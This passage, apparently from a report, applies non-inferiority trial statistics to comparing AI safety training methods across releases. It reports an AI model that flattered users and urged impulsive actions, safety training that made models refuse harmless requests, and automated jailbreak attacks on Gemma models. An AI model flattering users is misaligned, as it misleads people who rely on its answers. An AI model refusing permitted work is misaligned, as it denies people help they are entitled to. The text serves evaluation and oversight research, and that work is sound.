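Real training methods cause milder versions of this problem. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), safety training in many languages narrowed the safety gap between languages in the models where that gap was widest. But it also often made models refuse harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones, and it somewhat reduced general ability, more in school mathematics than in general knowledge.

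The second outcome has to measure the side effect people worry about. *Beyond Creed* (2026) compared several ways of framing the rules in safety-training data. The safest version scored within 0.24 points of the best on a general-knowledge test in every model family, and the paper concludes that it does not refuse too much. But questions on such a test rarely look harmful, so a model could answer them all and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses.

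### Three joint hypotheses

A joint hypothesis combines several claims into one verdict. Three combinations suit a new training method.

| Design | Success requires | Null hypothesis | Error rate per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer and no less capable | lower harmful compliance, and every loss of ability within its margin | not safer, or some ability worse by its margin or more | 2.5% |
| More useful and no less safe | fewer needless refusals, and harmful compliance within its margin | not more useful, or less safe by the margin or more | 2.5% |
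| No worse on any kind of harm and better on at least one | every kind of harm within its margin, and at least one lower | some kind worse by its margin or more, or none better | 2.5% for non-inferiority, 2.5% divided by the number of kinds for superiority |

Method B fits the second design. Suppose A needlessly refuses 6% of 2,000 harmless requests and B refuses 4%. The 95% interval for the difference (B minus A) runs from −3.35 to −0.65 points, so B is superior on needless refusals. The interval for the difference in harmful compliance ends at +0.87 points, below the margin of 1 point, so B passes both tests and the trial succeeds.

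Neither test needs a stricter error rate, because B has to pass both. If B were exactly 1 point less safe than A, it would pass the safety test in only 2.5% of trials, however well it did on refusals. Requiring B to pass other tests as well can only lower the chance of a false success.

The third design differs because B needs to be better on only one kind of harm, which gives it several chances to succeed by luck. If B is no better than A on ten independent kinds of harm, and the developer tests each at 2.5%, there is a 22% chance that at least one test will falsely show superiority. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each superiority test would use 0.25%. The developer then needs about 60% more requests to detect a given improvement with the same power.

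### Ten kinds of harm

Requiring every test to pass lowers the trial's power. Suppose the developer tests ten independent kinds of harm for non-inferiority, each with 90% power. Even if B is exactly as safe as A on all ten, its chance of passing every test is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the trial would reject it about 65% of the time.

To get 90% power for the overall verdict, the developer can divide the 10% chance of failure equally among the ten tests and plan each for 99% power. The table applies this approach to different numbers of harms, assuming a 2% rate of each kind of harm under both methods and a margin of 1 percentage point for each.

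| Kinds of harm | Chance that all pass at 90% power each | Requests per kind and arm for 90% overall | Chance of a false superiority claim without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4,120 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 73% | 5,640 | 7% |
| 5 | 59% | 6,320 | 12% |
| 10 | 35% | 7,200 | 22% |
| 20 | 12% | 8,060 | 40% |

Testing ten kinds of harm would take 72,000 requests per arm. That is feasible for common harms, but the joint test becomes impractical if B is truly even slightly worse. If B were 0.3 points worse on every kind, with 5,000 requests for each, it would pass all ten tests only about 2% of the time.

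Assuming independence understates the joint power if a training run that is weak on fraud also tends to be weak on weapons. If the ten results always rose and fell together, the joint power would stay at 90%. The developer can estimate the correlation from repeated training runs, but should not assume a high one without evidence.

Developers already publish the kind of results the third design needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on three of nine categories of disallowed content and worse on six. On difficult prompts about extremism, unsafe answers rose from 0% to 7.5%. OpenAI judged the models "on par" because most of the declines were not statistically significant. Under the third design, the developer would have to show that each decline was smaller than the margin for that category.

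OpenAI investigated the decline on hateful content, from 94.3% acceptable answers to 86.8%, and found that it came from requests to translate hateful text, a task its policies allow. This explanation may well be right, but people look harder for grading errors when a result disappoints them. A protocol could require the same review of both models' answers in every category.

An overall verdict can also hide changes in opposite directions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking gave acceptable answers to every prompt about personal data, up from 96.6% for its predecessor, but that its harassment score fell from 81.5% to 74.7%. The company called overall safety "comparable" and acknowledged "light regressions" in some categories. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a "Pareto improvement" for GPT-6 Astra in handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. A Pareto improvement is better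 in at least one respect and worse in none, so demonstrating one statistically requires testing the outcomes jointly, with margins.

### OpenAI's test of safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues' work on safe-completions is the closest published comparison to a trial of A and B. Their controlled experiment changed only the safety training, using a set-up like that of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Each model answered every prompt four times. An automated grader marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point because the new model offered safe alternatives where the old one simply refused.

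Human reviewers also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of answers in random order, without the models' names. A second comparison used two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in much more than safety training.

| Outcome | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
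| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about +0.04 to +0.08 for the controlled difference in average safety. These errors are so small that they were probably calculated by treating each reviewer's rating as independent, although ratings of the same answer are related. Even if all the reviewers of an answer always agreed, the wider interval would still be above zero. By this measure the new model was both safer and more helpful, which is more than the second design requires.

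A trial protocol would have made this comparison more convincing by setting a severity scale and a safety margin for each type of request beforehand. Readers could then tell whether the small decline in safety on malicious requests for illicit help was acceptable.

The protocol would also have measured helpfulness over all answers. Averaging only the safe ones compares the models on different sets of prompts, because each model's average leaves out the prompts it answered unsafely. A model's average could even rise if it gave unsafe answers to the prompts where its safe answers were least helpful. Comparing the share of all answers that are both safe and helpful would avoid this problem.

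Severity has the same problem when researchers calculate it only among unsafe answers. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model with 10 serious failures out of 20 would seem to improve if it added 80 mild ones, because the serious share would fall from 50% to 10%. Yuan and colleagues also report severity over all answers, which avoids this problem, and safe-completions still performs better.

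Finally, a protocol would have specified repeated training runs, since the controlled experiment compares only one model of each kind.

A later criticism shows how much the choice of comparator matters. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful responses in ChatGPT than GPT-4o, and blamed safe-completions. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Still, it shows that GPT-5 beating o3 on OpenAI's prompts doesn't establish how it compares with GPT-4o on prompts written by others.

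### A study that set a limit on lost ability

The alignment tax is the ability a model loses through alignment training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tested for this loss with a margin fixed in advance. This Yuan is an independent researcher, not the lead author of the OpenAI paper. Yuan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on pairs of better and worse answers about company filings, and repeated the training with eight seeds.

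The joint hypothesis was that accuracy on each of three tasks would change by less than 5 points in either direction. On every task, the 90% intervals had to stay within that limit whether Yuan calculated them across training runs or across test items. At least seven of the eight runs also had to stay within it individually.

| Task | Accuracy before and after | Change (points) | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across items | Equivalent |
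|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5% to 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | shown |
| Writing a command for a software tool | 98.8% to 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | not shown |
| Sorting questions into five categories | 93.8% to 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | no |

The joint hypothesis failed because of the sorting task. Averaging the three tasks would have given a loss of 11 points, which is not representative of any of them.

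The software task would have passed if Yuan had accounted only for variation between runs. It failed because 28 of the 45 newly wrong answers came from five of the 160 items, so a different set of items could plausibly have shown a loss of more than 5 points. Even the observed loss of 3.5 points nearly quadrupled the error rate, so a 5-point margin is generous for a task that a model almost always gets right. Yuan acknowledges that the margin was a personal judgement.

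Yuan did not correct for multiple tests, which is right for a claim that requires all three tasks to pass. But once that claim had failed, the finding that extraction was unaffected was one of three separate claims, any of which could have passed by chance, with a combined error rate of up to 15%. The extraction result would survive a correction because the estimate is more than five standard errors inside the lower limit. In a less clear case, a developer who wants to fall back on separate claims should include a correction for them in the plan.

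Setting the scoring rule beforehand also prevented a false alarm. Partway through training, the model began to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Its average accuracy on extraction was 62% under strict scoring but 99% under the rule Yuan had adopted for the main runs, which ignored such differences in form.

Yuan had already done pilot runs with two of the eight seeds when writing the preregistered plan, and recorded the plan's date only in files that became public months later, so outsiders can't confirm when it was final. The training data was also unrelated to refusing harmful requests. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to test for lost ability than as an estimate of how much ability models lose in safety training.

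### Guardrail measures in product experiments

Companies that run websites and apps already use joint rules for routine decisions. In an A/B test, they show a change to a random group of users and compare them with users who keep the old version. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule used at the music service Spotify. Success measures are those the change should improve, such as minutes of music played, and guardrail measures are those it must not damage, such as minutes of podcasts played. Spotify ships a change only if at least one success measure is superior and all the guardrail measures are non-inferior.

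With *S* success measures and *G* guardrails, the corrections are:

- Test each success measure at the overall error rate divided by *S*.
- Test each guardrail at the full error rate.
- Plan every test for a power of 1 − β/(*G* + 1), where β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change.

Schultzberg and colleagues prove that these settings keep both error rates within their limits, regardless of how the measures are correlated. Without the power correction, ten independent guardrails with 80% power each would all pass less than 11% of the time.

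In a non-inferiority test, the significance level protects against missing a real regression. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?*, a glossary entry for its customers, attributes that protection to the power correction, but extra power makes the company less likely to reject a harmless change. A developer worried about missing harm therefore needs a stricter significance level or a tighter margin.

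The full Spotify rule also requires that no measure is significantly worse and that the experiment passes every quality check, such as whether the two groups of users have the planned sizes. In a safety trial, detecting a positive control could serve as one of these checks.

Spotify's full rule requires that no measure be significantly worse, so it would reject B in the earlier example with 50,000 requests per arm, where B was non-inferior but demonstrably less safe than A. Spotify's glossary gives a more lenient example, in which a change slows a page by 20 milliseconds, with an interval from 5 to 35. The team may ship the change because the margin is 50, although the full rule could block it because the page is demonstrably slower.

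Before the trial, a developer has to decide how to treat a proven loss that falls within the margin. Blocking the release for every such loss removes the tolerance the margin was meant to give, because a large enough trial can detect even a trivial loss. A proven loss within the margin could lead to a review for mild harms, but it should block the release for the most serious ones.

### The outcome that OpenAI did not measure

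Guardrails protect only the outcomes that the developer measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

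Before the release, standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because people often like being agreed with, so the harm that the trial needed to detect could improve the success measure. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and the A/B test relied partly on the same ratings. A developer should therefore judge a method by at least one outcome that its training did not reward.

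OpenAI had also tested the update's components separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that combining them may have caused the problem. The trial therefore has to include the final model, even if every component has passed its own trial.

OpenAI already knew of the risk of sycophancy, and a non-inferiority test for it might have detected the problem. The company has since added such tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns that it cannot measure precisely. A trial plan could give expert testers similar power over releases by requiring the developer to turn any serious objection into a measured outcome before release.

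The same gap appeared with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version gave acceptable answers to 27.3% of a set of difficult mental-health prompts and 50.7% of prompts about emotional reliance on the chatbot. An updated version in October scored 92.6% and 97.6%. Neither test existed when the August version came out, and OpenAI built both around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favors the newer model. If a developer picks requests because A failed on them, B will look better even when the two are equally safe, because the selection leaves out the requests on which only B fails.

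Adding an outcome for every possible harm would again reduce the trial's statistical power. The developer can use full non-inferiority tests for the few outcomes that matter most and monitor the others for clear deterioration, as Spotify does with measures such as app crashes. This weaker check cannot show that a loss is small, but it would have a good chance of catching a change as obvious as the one in GPT-4o.

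### Planning the order of the claims

A developer may want to make several claims from one trial without correcting each of them. Fixed-sequence testing allows this if the plan lists the claims in order. The developer tests each at the full 2.5% and stops at the first failure. For A and B, the plan could be:

1. B's harmful compliance is within 1 point of A's. The interval ends at +0.87, so B passes.
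2. B refuses fewer harmless requests. The interval ends at −0.65, so B passes.
3. B's harmful compliance is lower than A's. The interval includes zero, so B fails and testing stops.
4. B makes fewer factual errors. The developer can't claim this, however good the result looks.

If the developer tests the claims in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, the chance of making any false claim stays at 2.5%, because the first untrue claim would have to pass its test before any later claim is tested. An early failure rules out every later claim, so the most important claims should come first.

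A trial with a single outcome can test superiority after non-inferiority without a correction for multiple testing, but EMA warns that this no longer holds if the trial also tests secondary outcomes. Suppose A and B are equally safe and refuse equally often. If the developer tests superiority on both outcomes after non-inferiority, each at 2.5%, the chance of at least one false claim of superiority is nearly 5%. EMA therefore wants even the step to superiority to be part of a planned testing procedure.

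Claiming non-inferiority after a failed superiority trial has problems beyond choosing the margin after the fact. The original comparator may be unsuitable. A developer who failed to beat a weak, outdated method would learn little from showing that the new method is almost as good. The estimand may also be wrong for a non-inferiority claim, and the trial may lack the positive control that such a claim needs.

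The confidence interval is the same whatever the developer had planned, so the developer should publish it and let readers compare it with their own limits. A company-wide margin set before the trial would also answer the complaint that the margin was chosen afterwards. But readers can't tell from the interval whether the grader missed subtle failures or the requests were too easy. A hospital may need years to repeat a failed trial, so it is tempting to salvage a result from the first one. A developer can write new requests, add a control, set the margin in advance and test the same two models again within days.

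## Replacing the incumbent again and again

When method B replaces method A, B becomes the incumbent, and the next candidate may be 1 percentage point worse than B. After five such replacements, the harmful compliance rate could rise from 2% to 7% without any failed trials. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline biocreep.

A rise to 7% is the worst case, and it would almost never happen by chance alone. A method exactly 1 point worse than the incumbent passes only 2.5% of the time, so five such methods in a row would all pass about once in 100 million attempts. A method that is only 0.5 points worse passes much more often, 39% of the time with 5,000 requests per arm.

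Developers can also try many candidates and submit the ones that look best. If a developer runs trials on 20 methods that are all 1 point worse than the incumbent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

How much safety declines depends mostly on the quality of the candidates. The table assumes that the candidates' true differences from the incumbent have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that each candidate that passes becomes the next incumbent.

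| Average candidate | Expected rate after five replacements, 5,000 requests per arm | Same, 50,000 requests per arm |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the incumbent | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.15 points worse | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.3 points worse | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The larger trials allow more decline because their intervals are narrower. With 5,000 requests, a candidate passes only if its observed loss is below about 0.43 points, but with 50,000 it can pass with a loss of 0.82. A developer who runs larger trials should therefore also tighten the margin.

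### What happened in series of drug trials

Fleming describes how biocreep could have happened with antifungal drugs for patients who have a fever and few white blood cells. The first drug came into use in the 1970s after trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence that it worked. The second drug had the same success rate as the first, 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −12 to −0.1 points. The FDA's advisers found the evidence inadequate. With a 15-point non-inferiority margin, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug could then have won approval by coming within 15 points of voriconazole.

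The second drug's success rate was 49% in one trial and 30% in the next, partly because the two trials defined persistent fever differently. A developer who changes graders between releases would likewise find it hard to compare the first model with the third.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated sequences of one placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials. Each new drug had to preserve half of its comparator's effect. When drug effects stayed constant, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 6% of sequences, and a harmful one in at most 1%. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily from 95% to 45%, those maximums rose to 16.3% and 4.9%. Larger trials helped less in that case. Ignoring the uncertainty about the comparator's effect led to the approval of ineffective drugs in up to 48% of sequences.

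The first trial also mattered a great deal. Sequences that ended badly tended to start with an unusually high estimate of the first drug's effect, which made every later comparison too easy to pass.

These results are less reassuring for AI developers than they look. In the main simulations, a new drug became the comparator only if its estimated effect was larger than the old one's, but a developer may adopt B because it is cheaper, even if it looks slightly less safe. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also counted a drug as a failure only if it had almost no benefit. By that standard, a model that complies with 7% of harmful requests would count as a success, because the untreated model complies with 40%.

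*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) used a stricter standard, which counts losing too much of the comparator's effect as harm. It found that the risk of bio-creep can be high even when drug effects stay constant, and recommended using the best available treatment as the comparator.

Reviews of real trials are mixed. For *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) collected the margins of 174 trials and simulated what would happen if 69% of new treatments were truly worse than their comparators. In the median trial, 56% of the treatments that passed would be worse. That share was 40% in cancer trials, which had stricter margins, and 63% in psychiatry and diabetes trials.

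Actual candidates seem to have been better than that. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, obtained the results of 63 registered trials, found that the new treatments were slightly better on average, and concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average". An average over many diseases can still hide a decline in one of them. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of such a decline for stents and artificial valves, because manufacturers often test each generation only against the previous one and use wide margins.

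The decline is faster when trials are bad at detecting differences between treatments. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. When that error happens, the worse treatment becomes the standard for the next trial. A grader that misses subtle harm could likewise let successive models get worse.

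### Policies for updating medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) covers a problem much closer to AI releases. The FDA had proposed letting companies update diagnostic software without a new review each time, as long as they followed a procedure agreed in advance. The paper examines which procedures would prevent biocreep when a company can propose a new version every month, including worse ones.

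An update is acceptable under this rule if it is non-inferior on every outcome and superior on at least one. In the simulations, the outcomes were sensitivity and specificity, each with a margin of 5 percentage points.

Requiring each update to improve one measure does not by itself prevent decline. Suppose the first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after both, sensitivity and specificity are each 1.25 points lower than at the start. A developer could make the same trades between harmful compliance and needless refusals.

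Feng and colleagues compared four ways of testing an update:

- *Against the last approved version.* Each test has an error rate of 5%, and every approval changes the comparator.
- *Against the first version.* The error rate is the same, but the comparator never changes.
- *Against all approved versions, with a fixed error budget.* The update must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.
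- *Against all approved versions, with a budget that can grow.* The company can earn a larger budget by proving improvements.

The fixed budget limits the expected number of bad approvals, meaning approvals of an update that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals over a window of 15 rounds. Each new candidate uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once that candidate's test falls outside the window. Without the window, the budget would eventually run out and the company could no longer approve anything.

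The procedure is a form of fixed-sequence testing. It compares a candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. It also allows several analyses as data accumulate, with stricter thresholds to account for the repeated testing.

Under the fourth policy, the budget grows when an approved version proves superior to the previous benchmark, the last version to have proved such an improvement. If every approval increased the budget, a company could easily exploit the policy by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

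### How the policies performed

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In the first, every candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one outcome and 1.25 points better on the other, and the outcome that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. In the second, candidates improved for 15 rounds, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity and specificity of the final version.

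| Policy | Slow decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% and 78.7% | 69.7% and 69.7% |
| Test against the last approved version | 71.5% and 71.9% | 80.1% and 80.1% |
| Test against the first version | 77.9% and 77.8% | 74.9% and 74.9% |
| Test against all, fixed budget | 77.8% and 78.1% | 79.9% and 79.9% |
| Test against all, budget that can grow | 77.7% and 78.2% | 79.9% and 79.9% |

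In the first simulation, testing against the last approved version consistently led to biocreep. Over roughly nine approved updates, both outcomes fell by about 7 points, more than the margin. The other policies held the loss to about 1 point.

Testing against the first version failed in the second simulation because, once the software had improved, an update much worse than the current version could still beat the first. The policy approved more than 40 updates, many of which made the software worse, and the final version was 5 points worse than under the policies that tested against all approved versions.

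Stricter policies delay good updates. When the company retrained its software on a growing set of patient data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95% or 96%. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% with the fixed budget and 92.2% when the company approved every update without testing. The delay was also noticeable when every candidate was a large improvement.

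The policies with error budgets failed when changes in the patient population altered which version was better. In that simulation, each candidate was worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain times. The fixed-budget policy approved some candidates at those times, and the final version's sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the original. The policy still rarely made errors when performance changed over time but the ranking of the versions did not.

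Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking is stable before using such a policy. They also suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Rules for frequent model releases

A developer that releases several models a year could adapt these policies, although none of the rules below is established practice in AI. The simplest rule is to include the same older model in every trial as an anchor. In migraine research, *A victim of its own progress* recommends a similar approach, with non-inferiority margins based partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials.

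Suppose each new method is truly 0.3 points worse than the one before, and the developer uses a margin of 1 point and 5,000 requests per arm. The table gives each method's chance of passing, assuming all the earlier ones were released.

| Release | True rate | Passes against the last release | Passes against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 62% | 27% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 57% | 5% |
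| 4 | 3.2% | 53% | under 1% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 49% | under 0.1% |

Later models may improve on the anchor, so the developer should also compare each candidate with the safest model released so far. Otherwise, if one release lowers the rate to 1%, the next could go back up to almost 3% and still pass the comparison with A. All the models can answer the same new requests in one trial. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* uses this approach to find the shortest effective treatment, testing all the durations together instead of shortening the treatment over a series of trials.

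*A cumulative loss budget* limits the total decline since the anchor, for example to 1 point. The developer should measure this total by comparing the newest model directly with the anchor, because adding up the upper limits from separate trials would be far too strict. If five trials in a row found no difference, their upper limits would still add up to about 2.7 points, while one direct comparison would give an upper limit of 0.55.

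The developer also needs to limit errors across all the trials, because each one is another chance to approve a bad model by luck. The developer can again use the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 2.5% among the planned releases. The software study's limit of 0.2 bad approvals would be too lenient for severe harms.

A third option is to shrink the margin with each release. Margins of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 points and so on never add up to more than 1 point. But each halving quadruples the number of requests needed, so with both methods at 2%, the third trial would need about 264,000 per arm and the fourth more than a million. Comparing every release with the anchor at a margin of 1 point takes about 4,100 per arm. Shrinking the margin therefore makes sense mainly when the anchor is no longer available.

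Finally, the developer could require superiority once a year or at every fourth release. If no candidate proved safer than the current model, the developer would have to keep that model or go back to a safer one. This rule would force the developer to recover any small losses. For a harm that the incumbent almost never causes, a limit on the total loss is more realistic.

### Whether an old anchor still means anything

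An anchor can become outdated as attacks and capabilities change. If new attacks defeat A, a new model can match it without being safe. An old model may also be too weak to carry out a harmful task that takes many steps. Its failure to complete the task would then look like safety and make every newer model look less safe by comparison.

The developer can solve part of this problem by testing the anchor again on current requests instead of reusing its old score. The developer can also remove the difference in capability by training the new base model with the old method, so that the anchor is method A rather than one particular model. This requires an extra training run for each new base model. If A no longer works under current conditions, it is a poor standard for any successor, and the developer needs an absolute limit as well. The same difficulty applies to the European Union's code of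 practice for AI developers, which allows comparisons with an earlier reference model.

Attacks need more careful updating than ordinary requests do. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to develop attacks against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that Gemma had answered and that the answer was harmful.

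| Model | Success of attacks developed against it | Success of plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Attacks developed against one generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time against another. A developer who tested Gemma 3 with the attacks developed against Gemma 2 would have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer than Gemma 2, when it was probably more vulnerable. The developer therefore has to search for new attacks on every model in the trial, including the anchor.

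The table also suggests that safety does not rise steadily from one version to the next. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in all three runs of the search. But with only three runs per model, even complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10, and Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The automated judge may also be unreliable, since a larger model agreed with only 74% of its "harmful" verdicts in a small audit. The models also differ in size, and the last two can process images, so it is unclear from the study which change made Gemma 3 more vulnerable. Some other developers' models have also done worse than their predecessors. In the benchmark of rule-breaking by AI agents, four of the nine new models broke the rules more often than the models they replaced.

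A comparison with the last release is least informative when that release was a setback, as Gemma 3 was. A successor with an attack success rate of 30% would have counted as an improvement on Gemma 3 even though it was clearly worse than Gemma 1 and Gemma 2.

Even Gemma 4 was less safe than Gemma 2 in some respects. Attacks that asked for misinformation succeeded 53% of the time, up from 17%, although the success rate for cybercrime attacks fell from 47% to 2%. An anchor comparison therefore needs a separate loss budget for each kind of harm.

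### Reusing the same test requests

A developer who keeps reusing the same 5,000 test requests will gradually fit its models to them, partly through selection. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true harmful compliance rate of 2.5%. If their errors on the test are independent, the best one will score about 2.1% by luck. The developer who picks it will see an improvement that disappears on new requests.

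Models come to fit the test faster when the developer studies the failures. If A fails on 100 of the requests and the team writes training examples to fix those failures, the next model could fail on close to 0% of the test requests while still failing on 2% of similar requests. This can happen even if nobody puts the test itself into the training data.

Keeping the anchor fixed makes the problem worse if later models adapt to the test. Each new release then appears to move further ahead of A, which can hide a real decline. If developers used the anchor's failures to guide the training of its successors, the comparison favours the successors from the start.

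The error guarantees in the study by Feng and colleagues depend on testing each update with newly collected patient data. Feng and colleagues also mention methods that protect a reused test set in machine-learning competitions. One such method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear amount, so competitors learn less about the test from each attempt. Such methods make information about the test leak more slowly, but they cannot add requests about new kinds of harm to it.

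As with leaked tests, the better remedy is to write new requests for every release and have the anchor answer them too. The developer can then use the old requests for research and training. If writing a full new set is too expensive, an independent group could keep part of the test secret and report only whether a model passed.

### Watching for changes after release

A released model can change when its developer fine-tunes it or alters the system around it. Weekly checks with an ordinary significance test would eventually raise a false alarm, because each check is another chance of error. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that allows a check after every batch of answers.

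The test sends the same prompts to a stored baseline model and the current one, and scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. It then works like a series of bets:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. A small neural network looks for a pattern in earlier scores that separates the two models.
3. The auditor bets that the pattern will hold for the next batch. The stake grows if it does and shrinks if it doesn't.
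4. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the model has changed.

When the models are alike, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the stake reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs. A tolerance setting makes each bet less profitable, so small changes do not trigger an alarm.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to remove its safety training and saved ten versions along the way. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes, and it needed only hundreds of prompts to detect larger ones. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

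The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of apparently unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation. All five models became more toxic, and the test detected the change in each when the tolerance was set to the change that different sampling settings would cause. The worst model, trained partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

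A developer could run this test on B after release and repeat the full non-inferiority trial whenever it raises an alarm. A lack of alarms would not show that B is still within the margin, because the test's default assumption, rejected only on strong evidence, is that nothing important has changed. The tolerance also applies to any difference between the two sets of scores, including an improvement, and does not translate directly into percentage points of harmful compliance.

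Rare harms take longer to detect than toxicity, which has a score for every answer. To detect a rise in a model's rate of harmful compliance from 2% to 3%, even a well-designed test of this type would need roughly 3,000 requests to each model on average. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

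Both models receive the same prompts, so a change in what users ask does not by itself cause a false alarm. This also means the test will miss a new attack that works equally well on the stored model and the current one, so the developer should also track the current model's harmful compliance rate on recent attacks.

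## Existing rules and who should run the comparison

The European Union already lets AI developers skip some safety checks if they show that a new model is no riskier than an older one. The rule is part of a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule.

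That chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. Developers must always consider four of them: weapons of mass destruction, large cyber-attacks, loss of human control over a model, and manipulation of large groups or powerful people. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for one risk but not another.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

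Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set three conditions that a new model must meet in comparison with a "safe reference model":

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer can disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
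- The developer knows of no difference between the models, for instance in their design or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to believe that the risk has risen.

If the model qualifies, the developer does not have to get independent evaluators to test it for that risk before release, nor does it have to give them free access to the model afterwards. The developer may also be able to skip publishing a summary of its safety report and updating the report every six months. It still has to assess the risk itself, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the code.

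The rule suits smaller versions of a model the developer has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may not have to repeat all the work for Sonnet.

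### How the rule differs from a non-inferiority trial

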